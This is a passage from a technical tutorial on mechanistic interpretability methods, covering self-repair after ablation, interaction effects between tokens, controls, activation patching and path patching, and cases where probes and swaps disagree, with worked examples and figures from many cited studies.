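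Later layers can also make up for the loss, an effect researchers now call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might have encouraged the models to develop backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token, without any help from later layers. They define

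self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. On average, many heads in later layers were partly repaired, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation, the rescaling of the state before the output layer. Removing a head's output usually makes the final state smaller, and rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the state's size before and after the removal, then with nothing else responding,

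change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the old score is 10, the direct loss is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the score falls by only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda replaced one head's output on the tokens where it mattered most. The ratio was above 1 for 91 per cent of those tokens when they used the output from another prompt, 99 per cent when they used an average, and every token when they used zeros. They recommend avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation fixed.

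Another part comes from neurons that counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.35 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.15 instead of 0.5.

Ahmad and colleagues think that this second mechanism explains self-repair in general. On their account, the opposing components are already at work in the intact model, and the removal only releases their opposition, so no backup switches on. Of 81 components that the neurons under study could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in their task. It is less clear that their explanation covers all self-repair, since they studied mainly true-or-false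 judgements and chose components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth. They also attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response to normalisation, whereas Rushing and Nanda found that it could offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. The two figures measure different things, and Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal, which need not shrink the state as removing a head's output does.

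These experiments removed heads, neurons or layers. Removing a token's state also changes what later layers receive, so similar compensation seems likely, but its size would have to be measured. Either way, a small drop doesn't show that the contribution was small.

### Copies and joint need

Even without any compensation, removing tokens one at a time can give the wrong picture. Take the fourth and seventh dots in two imaginary models. In the first, both dots hold 74 and either copy is enough. In the second, the fourth dot holds 74 and the seventh holds 6, and the model needs both to find the sum. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

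| States left in place | Copies | Joint need |
|---|---|---|
| Both dots | 80 | 80 |
| Fourth dot only | 80 | 30 |
| Seventh dot only | 80 | 30 |
| Neither dot | 30 | 30 |

In the first model, removing either dot alone causes no drop, so an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that the copies don't matter. In the second model, which needs both dots, removing either one causes a drop of 50 points. Adding the two drops would credit the dots with 100 points, although removing both causes a drop of only 50.

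Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among contributors, solve the adding-up problem. They average a token's contribution over every order in which the tokens could be restored. With two tokens,

score of the fourth dot = ½ × (fourth only − neither) + ½ × (both − seventh only)

For copies this is ½ × (80 − 30) + ½ × (80 − 80) = 25. For joint need it is ½ × (30 − 30) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 25. By symmetry, the seventh dot also gets 25 in both models. The scores now add up to 50, but they are identical for two models that work in opposite ways. They would be 25 and 25 again if each dot independently added 25 points. A single score per token leaves out how the tokens combine, so the experimenter has to remove the pair as well and calculate

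extra damage = drop from removing both − drop from removing the fourth − drop from removing the seventh

This is 50 for copies, −50 for joint need and 0 for independent contributions.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the same distinction using logic gates, with OR for copies and AND for joint need. They prove that removing parts from an intact model can find complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoring parts to a damaged model can find complete OR gates but not complete AND gates. In the example, wiping both dots and then restoring one gains 50 points if the dots hold copies and nothing if both are needed, so the experiment is worth running in both directions. When they applied their method to language models, OR gates mostly joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates joined different functions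 that were all necessary.

Testing pairs isn't always enough, because if three dots hold copies, removing any two still leaves accuracy at 80 per cent. Ten dots form 1,013 groups of two or more, and testing them all on 1,000 questions would take about a million runs for each choice of layers. It takes fewer runs to remove all ten dots' states first and, if accuracy falls, restore the dots singly and in small groups to see what brings it back.

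In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer another shortcut. They remove the parts already known to matter, then see which other parts have become more important. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. The correct name's lead over the other name was 2.57, and removing these heads reduced it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the first removal identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

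The same procedure would work for dots. In the copies example, removing the seventh dot has no effect at first but lowers the score by 50 points once the fourth is gone. Finding no backup is less conclusive than finding one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models again after removing the components it had identified and found no strong, compact replacement. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

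### Controls

Removing almost anything can hurt a model, so the first control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen positions in the same way. For the fourth dot, the fairest comparison is with other dots. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a control of this kind. Across 12 models, it blocked attention to the key words of a question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and measured how this changed a probe's prediction of whether the model's answer was right. For some questions the prediction changed a lot, whereas blocking randomly chosen question words made almost no difference. The key words evidently supplied information to the state that the probe read, but the experiment doesn't show that the model's own answer depended on them, because it measured only the probe's prediction.

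Matching the number of positions may not be enough if one removal disturbs the model much more than another. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets exposed the backups no better than chance (AUC about 0.40), so the size of the disturbance couldn't explain the original result.

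A second control is to make the same removal on unrelated tasks, where it should do little harm. This can reveal that the removed components matter for many tasks, which a comparison with random sets can miss. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing these components did more harm than removing random sets of the same size and type. But with one method of finding the components, removing a task's own set hurt it only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The components were important, but largely across tasks. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

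When the tokens are filler dots, the unrelated task should also be one that benefits from filler, such as naming the last letter of a capital city. If the model doesn't need the dots for a task, removing the fourth dot won't hurt its performance on that task, even if that dot does something general.

The third control is a dose curve. Instead of replacing the state all at once, the experimenter mixes it with the average in steps:

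new state = (1 − k) × original state + k × average state

with k at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A steady decline is what we'd expect if the model gradually loses something it uses. If performance holds up to k = 1 but collapses when zeros replace the state, the abnormal vector is the more likely cause. It's better to plot the score or probability of "80" than accuracy, because a smooth fall in the score can produce a sudden change of answer. The doses should also stay within the range of normal states. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were close to linear within that range but levelled off beyond it.

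### What a removal can support

If wiping all ten dots' states removes the gain from filler, and the controls hold, the experimenter can claim that the gain depends on those states as a group. If wiping only the fourth dot's state lowers accuracy, that is good evidence that the model uses that state. Showing that only this dot carries the number requires more evidence, including a search for backups after the removal.

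None of these results shows what the state represents, because removing it gives no reason to expect a particular wrong answer. Replacing the state with an average over suitable questions can show that the missing information depends on the first element, but the element's name and atomic number vary together across those questions, so this test can't separate them. Removing only the direction a probe uses to read 74 is more precise, though that direction may also carry part of the representation of tungsten itself.

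## Swapping a token's state between matched prompts

A swap is the most direct test of what a token's state contains because, unlike a removal, it lets us predict a particular wrong answer. If the fourth dot supplies the first number, inserting its state from the gold question (79) into the tungsten run should change the answer from 80 to 85. The prompts differ only in the element, so any difference between the two states must come from it, and an answer of 85 means the inserted state carried something specific to gold.

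### Building the pair and running the swap

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the fact under test, and check that they have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its states.
3. Run the model on the target prompt and record its output.
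4. Run the target prompt again, but replace the state at one layer and position with the donor's, and let everything after it compute as usual.
5. Compare the three outputs, then repeat for other layers, positions and pairs.

A state reflects many facts about the prompt, but a swap can reveal only those that differ within the pair, so the choice of prompts matters a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with an Italian version shows where the model keeps the language of the prompt, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. In the tungsten sum, changing "tungsten" to "gold" traces the first element and changing "carbon" to "oxygen" traces the second.

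The result can depend on which mention of a name differs between the two prompts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied the sentences about Mary and John in which three attention heads copy the right name. Their swaps missed most of these heads when they made the pair by changing the second "John" to "Mary", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the names in the opening clause.

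The prompts must be the same length so that the fourth dot is at the same position in both runs. The donor element's name therefore needs as many tokens as "tungsten", and the rest of this example assumes that "gold" does. Strict matching can rule out a lot of material. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) began with 190 pairs of meanings for words such as "bank". Only 66 to 86 of them, depending on the model, met their requirements on tokens, positions and how much the model's predictions differed.

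The two prompts also have to differ at or before the token whose state is swapped. One of Scott and colleagues' examples pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". The text up to and including "bank" is the same in both, so the state at "bank" is the same too, and swapping it can't change anything. Only the states at the words after "for" can differ.

An older method adds random noise to the key word's vector instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda recommend a real replacement word wherever one exists. In the Mary and John sentences, the copying heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With a real replacement, they kept this pattern with the names' roles reversed. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads then recovered all of the right name's advantage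 after a real replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information.

### Scoring the result

The usual measure is a difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before softmax. For this pair it is the logit of "85" minus the logit of "80". The restoration score then compares the swapped run with the two unedited ones:

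restoration score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In this formula "clean" means the donor run and "corrupted" the target run, although there is nothing wrong with the question about tungsten. Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the gold run, −4 in the tungsten run and +2 after the swap. The score is

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6 / 8 = 0.75

so the swap moved the model three quarters of the way from one answer to the other. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means that the logit difference fully matches the donor's. With these numbers, the model prefers 85 to 80 whenever the score is above 0.5.

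The score is unreliable if the two unedited runs hardly differ. If their logit differences were +0.2 and −0.2, a random shift of 0.2 would give a score of 0.5. The score is also undefined if the model splits numbers into digits, because "80" and "85" then begin with the same token. The experimenter would have to choose sums with different first digits.

A more serious weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda point out, is that damage to the model can look like success. Suppose the tungsten run gives "80" a logit of 12 and "85" a logit of 8. A swap that only disrupts the model might lower both to 7. The difference would then rise from −4 to 0, giving a score of 0.5, even though the logit of "85" has fallen. They therefore recommend also looking at each answer separately.

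Accuracy can hide a sizeable shift, as it can after a removal. Probability exaggerates effects near a tipping point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Into the clean run or the corrupted run

The direction of the swap determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. A corrupted prompt replaces tungsten with a made-up element, so the model has no first number to find. If inserting the fourth dot's state from the tungsten run into the corrupted run makes the model answer 80, that state is sufficient to restore the answer in this prompt. The opposite swap puts the state from the corrupted run into the tungsten run. If the model then fails to produce 80, the original state was necessary for the answer.

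Neither result implies the other. If the seventh dot also has a copy of 74, the fourth dot's state can be sufficient without being necessary. If the corruption also destroyed something else the model needs, the state can be necessary without being sufficient.

When both prompts are valid questions, inserting gold's state into the tungsten run tests whether gold's state is sufficient to produce 85 and whether tungsten's state was necessary for 80. The logit for 80 could fall without the logit for 85 rising, which is another reason to look at the two separately.

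Swapping a state can be enough to change the answer without showing where the model computed it. In a hypothetical circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the prediction, because that output already reflects what the earlier parts supplied. Similarly, the model computes its output from the state at the colon of "Answer:" after the last layer, so swapping that state will always produce the donor's answer, whether or not a dot ever held 79.

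### What a changed answer means

The swap is evidence about the state's content only if the model gives the donor's answer, 85. Even then, the state may have carried gold's name rather than its number, or acted through a route the model doesn't normally use. If the answer becomes 12 instead, either the model depended on the original state or the inserted state disturbed it, and an ablation could show the same thing.

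A swap can change the answer much more often than it produces the donor's answer. When Brauer and colleagues swapped whole rows of dots between systems of equations, the answer changed in 34.7 per cent of pairs but became the donor's answer in only 6.4 per cent. Reporting only the larger figure would hide the fact that most of the changed answers did not match the donor's.

Even the donor's answer can come up by chance if the model's mistakes tend to be close to the right number, so the experimenter should check how often 85 appears after swaps from elements other than gold. If no answer flips, the logits can still show whether the swap had an effect. If the logit for "85" rises much more than those for "84" and "86", the swap has moved the model towards gold's answer specifically. An equal rise would mean only that the swap had made 80 less likely.

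An unchanged answer is the hardest result to interpret. The information may have been somewhere else, other dots may have held 74 as well as the fourth, or the swap may have been made at the wrong layer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, adopts the first explanation.

### Why the layer matters

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) swapped states between two matched prompts in OLMo-2-13B, an open-weight model. The donor prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The target prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist". They swapped one state at a time, at 14 positions and across the layers. In the early layers, the swap that changed the answer was at the subject of the first sentence. In the late layers, it was at the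 last token, "the".

In the early layers, attention has not yet brought the subject's identity to the last token, so swapping that token's state is not useful. By the late layers, the last token already has the identity, so changing the state at "actor" comes too late.

The early success at the subject is also less informative than the late one, because replacing the state at "actor" with the state at "linguist" near the first layer is almost the same as rewriting the sentence. Dots don't have this problem because they are the same token in both prompts.

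In Garg and Beck's number sequences, the effect moved to a similar place, with nearly all of it ending up at the position where the model makes its prediction.

The right depth can differ even between two sizes of the same model. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, told Llama models that they loved a certain number and then had them complete "My favorite animal is the". The number slightly affects which animals the model favours. Velmurugan swapped the state at the last token between prompts with different numbers, at five depths, and fitted

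score after swap = a + b × donor's score + c × target's score

where each score measures how strongly the model favours an animal over the others. If the output follows the donor, b is near 1 and c near 0.

| Depth of the swap | b in the 8B model | b in the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Half | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| Three quarters | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| About nine tenths | 0.780 | 0.948 |
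| Near the end | 0.974 | 0.984 |

At the halfway layer, the 70B model's output already followed the donor's state, while the 8B model's output still followed the target (c was 0.943). An experimenter who chose that layer for the 8B model because it worked in the 70B model would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the last token didn't matter.

A swap at layer 40 also can't undo what later tokens have already read from the dot at earlier layers. Replacing the dot's keys and values at every layer avoids this, and Brauer and colleagues did the same with their rows of filler.

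### Groups of positions

When no single position moves the answer, perhaps because several hold copies, swapping them together may do so.

In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) used prompts that redefined a word as its opposite, as in "small means big", and then asked about the redefined word. The word's usual meaning interfered, and the model favoured the right answer less strongly than in a control prompt that redefined a more neutral word. Wang swapped in states from the control prompt at the redefined word, at its new meaning and at the later mention of the redefined word. Swapping all three gave restoration scores of 0.92 to 1.06 in five small models, while the best pair of positions gave 0.59 to 0.89. In three of the models, however, the chosen layer was the second or third, where swaps at the redefined word come close to rewriting the prompt. The swap at the new meaning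 is better evidence because that token was the same in both prompts.

A successful group swap only supports a claim about the group. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of joint swaps over neighbouring layers was typically at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest trying single layers first and using groups only when the individual effects are small.

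Swapping every position at one layer is a useful check on the code, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the donor run and the output must match the donor's. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that process speech, reports that swapping all positions sometimes moved the output in the wrong direction, while swapping only the answer position worked more consistently. This shouldn't happen with fully matched prompts, so perhaps the recordings did not line up token by token, though the paper describes the result as expected when so many states change.

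### Following the route from one token to another

An ordinary swap at the fourth dot affects every later position that reads from it, while path patching limits the change to one route. For example, the experimenter can let "Answer:" read gold's keys and values at the fourth dot while the later dots still read tungsten's. If this moves the answer to 85, "Answer:" reads the number directly from the fourth dot. If only the ordinary swap moves the answer to 85, the information probably passes through later dots.

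Heimersheim and Nanda use the method to distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens that effect. Altering only the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second arrangement.

The number of paths grows quickly. Ten dots and the colon alone form 55 pairs of positions, and each pair has many layers and attention heads. Researchers therefore use an approximation called edge attribution patching, where an edge is a connection between two components:

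estimated effect = (donor value − target value) × slope

The slope is how fast the logit difference changes with the value. If a value is 2 in the target run and 5 in the donor run, and raising it by 1 adds 0.1 to the logit difference, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The method adds up these products over all the numbers in a vector. It assumes that the slope stays constant, so it is better for finding candidates than for confirming them.

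Most automatic versions of this method add up each connection's effects over all positions, so they can't support a claim about one token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also distorts the results. Effects of +3 at one position and −3 at another cancel out, so an important connection can look irrelevant. Among the top 1 per cent of connections for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, rankings with and without cancellation disagreed on 17.1 per cent of the entries. Repeating one ranking on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9 per cent. Adding up effects can also rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position.

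Their method scores connections separately at each position, including those that run between positions. To combine prompts of different lengths, it uses a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans. For example, "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and a similar sentence about the Black Plague both have a span called "Subject", although one subject is longer. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages them across prompts. On a task with sentences like these, the resulting circuit (the set of connections that performs the task) had orders of magnitude fewer connections than an ordinary circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

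The spans have to come in the same order in every prompt, and the method can't distinguish tokens within a span. If a schema had one span for "filler", the method couldn't show whether the fourth dot or the seventh carries the representation. The choice of spans mattered even in the task with years. A language model's schema put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and small circuits built on it were less faithful than those built on a human schema that split the year in two. The schema also aligns only the scores from different prompts, so each prompt still needs a donor that matches it position by position.

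### Controls

Before trusting a move to 85, the experimenter should check that other swaps don't produce it.

| Swap into the tungsten run | Expected if the fourth dot alone carries the first number | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth dot's own state | Exactly the same output | A mistake in the code |
| A vector of zeros | No special rise in "85" | Any disturbance favours "85" |
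| The fourth dot's state from an unrelated question | No special rise in "85" | Any realistic state will do |
| Gold's states at the other dots, but not the fourth | Little movement towards 85 | Other dots carry the number too |
| The fourth dot's state from "tungsten plus oxygen" | The answer stays 80 | The dot also carries the second number or the sum |

The first control should leave the output unchanged. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that running the patching code without replacing anything reproduced the original probability exactly, and Velmurugan got zero error when inserting each state back into the run it came from.

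Zeros are a weak control because, as *reward-lens* (2026) also notes, they lie outside the model's normal range. A real donor may outperform them just because it is a normal state, so an unrelated donor is a fairer comparison. Wang kept two of the three swaps matched but took the state at the word's new meaning from another item, and the score fell for every item. The unrelated donors still lowered the logit of the familiar wrong answer, so tracking only that logit might have suggested that they worked. But they also lowered the right answer's logit much more than the matched donors did.

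An unrelated donor that keeps part of the target's content can be a useful control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors that follow the same rule as the target but with different tokens, so any effect that remains can't depend on the particular tokens. As a second control, the study swaps the same number of randomly chosen attention heads. It counts the result as evidence for its circuit only if the matched donor has a larger effect than both controls.

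Inserting a state from a donor with the same value of X tests whether any change of state would produce the effect. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) tries to correct a wrong answer by inserting a state from a run that answered the same prompt correctly. For comparison, it inserts a state from a different run that also went wrong. If both worked equally well, the correctness of the donor run would not explain the result.

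The target prompt can also serve as a control. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) takes a state from a prompt that spells out a constraint and inserts it into prompts where the constraint applies and others where it doesn't. Under a threshold set in advance, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the tempting wrong one had to move by more than 1 where the constraint applied, and by no more than 1 where it didn't. For the fourth dot, one could insert gold's state into a question that doesn't involve atomic numbers and check that "85" doesn't appear there.

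### Counting pairs, not runs

Like questions that share an element, swaps that share a prompt pair are not independent. Suppose an experimenter tests 50 pairs with 20 rewordings each, for a total of 1,000 swaps. If all the rewordings of a pair give the same result, a margin of error calculated as if the 1,000 results were independent will be too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

The remedy is to resample whole pairs. The experimenter draws 50 pairs at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps every measurement from each drawn pair, and recalculates the average score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of these averages gives the interval. This is best done on the difference in score between the matched donor and the control donor on the same target, since some targets are easier to move than others.

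Velmurugan used 128 pairs of numbers, two directions for each pair and 18 animals, which gave 4,608 measurements at each depth. The intervals came from resampling both pairs and animals 20,000 times, always keeping the two directions of a pair together. Leaving out any single pair changed the difference between the two models by less than 1 per cent.

Shuffling the donors as a control also exposed a mistake in Velmurugan's first analysis, which used subtraction instead of the regression. That analysis tested whether the change in output (patched − target) follows the difference between the prompts (donor − target). Both quantities contain the target's score, so they can rise and fall together even if the donor is irrelevant. For example, a swap that merely pulled every output towards the average would seem to follow the donor. Velmurugan switched to the regression before comparing the two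 models.

If gold is the donor in several pairs of element sums, those pairs aren't independent either. The experimenter should resample the elements as well, or use each element in only one pair.

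## When reading and swapping disagree

A probe and a swap can give opposite results for the same token. A probe might read 74 at the fourth dot with high accuracy, while inserting gold's state there leaves the answer at 80. Or the swap might change the answer to 85 even though no probe can find a number there. Neither outcome has to be a mistake, because a model may use information that probes can't read and may not use information that they can. Neuroscientists have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes work in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

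### Rhymes at the end of a line

A model completing a rhyming couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright," could choose "night" at the line break and write towards it, or it could start writing and go back to "fright" only when it needs the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for the future rhyme at the newline in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

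Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model was given the first lines and wrote its own second lines. Linear probes were trained on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyme word the model wrote, then tested on the other 200. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline did much better than probes at the tokens just after it, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models don't generally store information about tokens that far ahead.

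The newline's advantage over the next token grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, it was indistinguishable from zero.

The probes could have succeeded for a dull reason. The newline comes right after the rhyme word, so attention may bring the word's sound there without the model ever using it. To test this, Ma and Rui swapped states between first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the donor's word. They used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 lines for each. When they swapped a token's state at every layer, the percentages for the largest models were:

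| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

In the eleven smaller models, the newline swap never redirected more than 7 per cent of lines. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly relied on the newline, although probes could read the rhyme there in all three large models.

Swaps at single layers show that control of the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, only swapping the last word affected the rhyme. Around layer 30, the effect of that swap dropped sharply while the effect of swapping the newline rose. At layer 33, the newline swap redirected 63 per cent of lines (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word controlled the rhyme at every layer.

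The exact figure of 63 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. But the contrast with the other models is too large for sampling error to explain. The researchers also used far more prompts to test the effect of adding a vector that pushes a state towards another rhyme, and the newline again mattered only in Gemma-3-27B.

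The control swaps are less complete than they look. Inserting zeros, or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the donor's rhyme. But Ma and Rui report these controls for the last word, not for the newline. For the newline, the better control is the comma just before it, which is a separate token in Gemma. Swapping the comma's state had almost no effect at any layer. (Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat the comma and newline as one token, so the position under test isn't quite the same across the families.)

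The newline can get the rhyme from the last word only through attention, so the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible. Replacing any one head's output at the newline had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how much of the newline's attention went to the last word. Replacing the top three together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five redirected 46 per cent of lines.

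In a stricter test of the route through these heads, the researchers changed only the last word's state, recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57 per cent of lines, which was 90 per cent of the effect of swapping the newline's whole state. Random sets of heads had no effect, and with 15 heads the rate fell to 32 per cent. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, just before the rhyme starts to depend on the newline's state instead of the last word's. Changing a single head probably fails because the others still carry the original rhyme, so testing heads only one at a time would have missed all five.

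### Planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in smaller models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes the best-known case of planning at a newline, which comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's states down into features, directions that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

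The researchers weakened the two features and added one for "green" at each token in turn. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. The rest of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending.

In Haiku, reading and intervention agree at the newline, as they do in Gemma-3-27B. But the evidence is of a different kind, because adding a feature can give a state content that the model would never have put there, whereas a swap inserts a state that the model did produce. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

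Like Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-2-9B uses the newline. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) added rhyme vectors to the states of 23 models. Adding them at the last word of the first line worked in all of the models, but adding them at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. In these two, adding them at the newline worked slightly less well than at the last word, perhaps because some information reaches the second line directly from the last word.

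Models that don't use the newline can rhyme by attending to the first line while writing the second. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes such a mechanism. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of verse direct attention back to the end of the first line, and attention copies information about the rhyme from there.

A state can also affect the output without affecting the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Swapping the newline's state at every layer moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without a swap, a difference that could easily be chance. But the new line opened with the donor's rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 without a swap. So the model used something from the newline's state for the next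 word, though apparently not for the rhyme several words later.

### Counting shapes in an image

Conversely, a token can affect the answer even though a probe reads it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision model that counts black squares and rectangles. The model treats each patch of an image as a token and produces the count from an extra token called CLS. Unlike a chat model, it lets every token attend to every other, so information can also flow from later positions to earlier ones.

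The model answered 2 for an image with shapes A and B, and 1 for an image with A alone. In the middle layers, moving A's state from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Shape A looks the same in both images, so by those layers its state evidently reflects something about the rest of the image.

Huang and Chang also trained probes to read the total count from single tokens.

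| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does a swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape | Final | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | Yes |

Their tentative explanation is that CLS collects information from the shapes during the middle layers. A swap at CLS in those layers has no lasting effect, because the shapes keep adding information to it afterwards. By the final layers CLS has collected this information, so the count at the shapes no longer matters.

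The probe probably read the middle layers poorly because its task was harder than the swap's. It had to choose the exact count from ten options after training on about 750 images, while the swap only had to change the model's answer from 1 to 2, which a rough signal could do. In one test, the donor image had three shapes and the target image had one of them. Swapping that shape's state raised the answer to 2 but never to 3, so the state seems to carry an imprecise count. The same general pattern appeared in 20 pairs of images, all in one model.

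In a related example from language models, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its states. For the task of naming a country's capital, one vector scored 0.88 in a Llama model, while the logit lens scored only 0.06 at finding the capital in the intermediate layers. The paper's explanation is that the vectors carry an instruction about what to compute rather than an answer such as "Paris".

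### The part of a state that a probe reads

Even if the model uses a token's state, it may rely on a different part of that state from the one the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A probe at the last token of the prompt, in layer 20, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.98).

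The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a state as a sum of features from a fixed list, in this case of 16,384:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its activation, which is zero for most features in any one state. The dot product w · dᵢ, where w is the probe's direction, measures how closely the feature aligns with the probe. The researchers ranked the features by this alignment, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would have given fewer than one.

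They then subtracted sets of features from the state and counted how many answers flipped:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the probe-only features affected the probe more than it affected the model. It shifted the probe's reading by 24 per cent, whereas removing the shared features shifted the reading by 5 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so a general breakdown didn't cause the flips in its answers.

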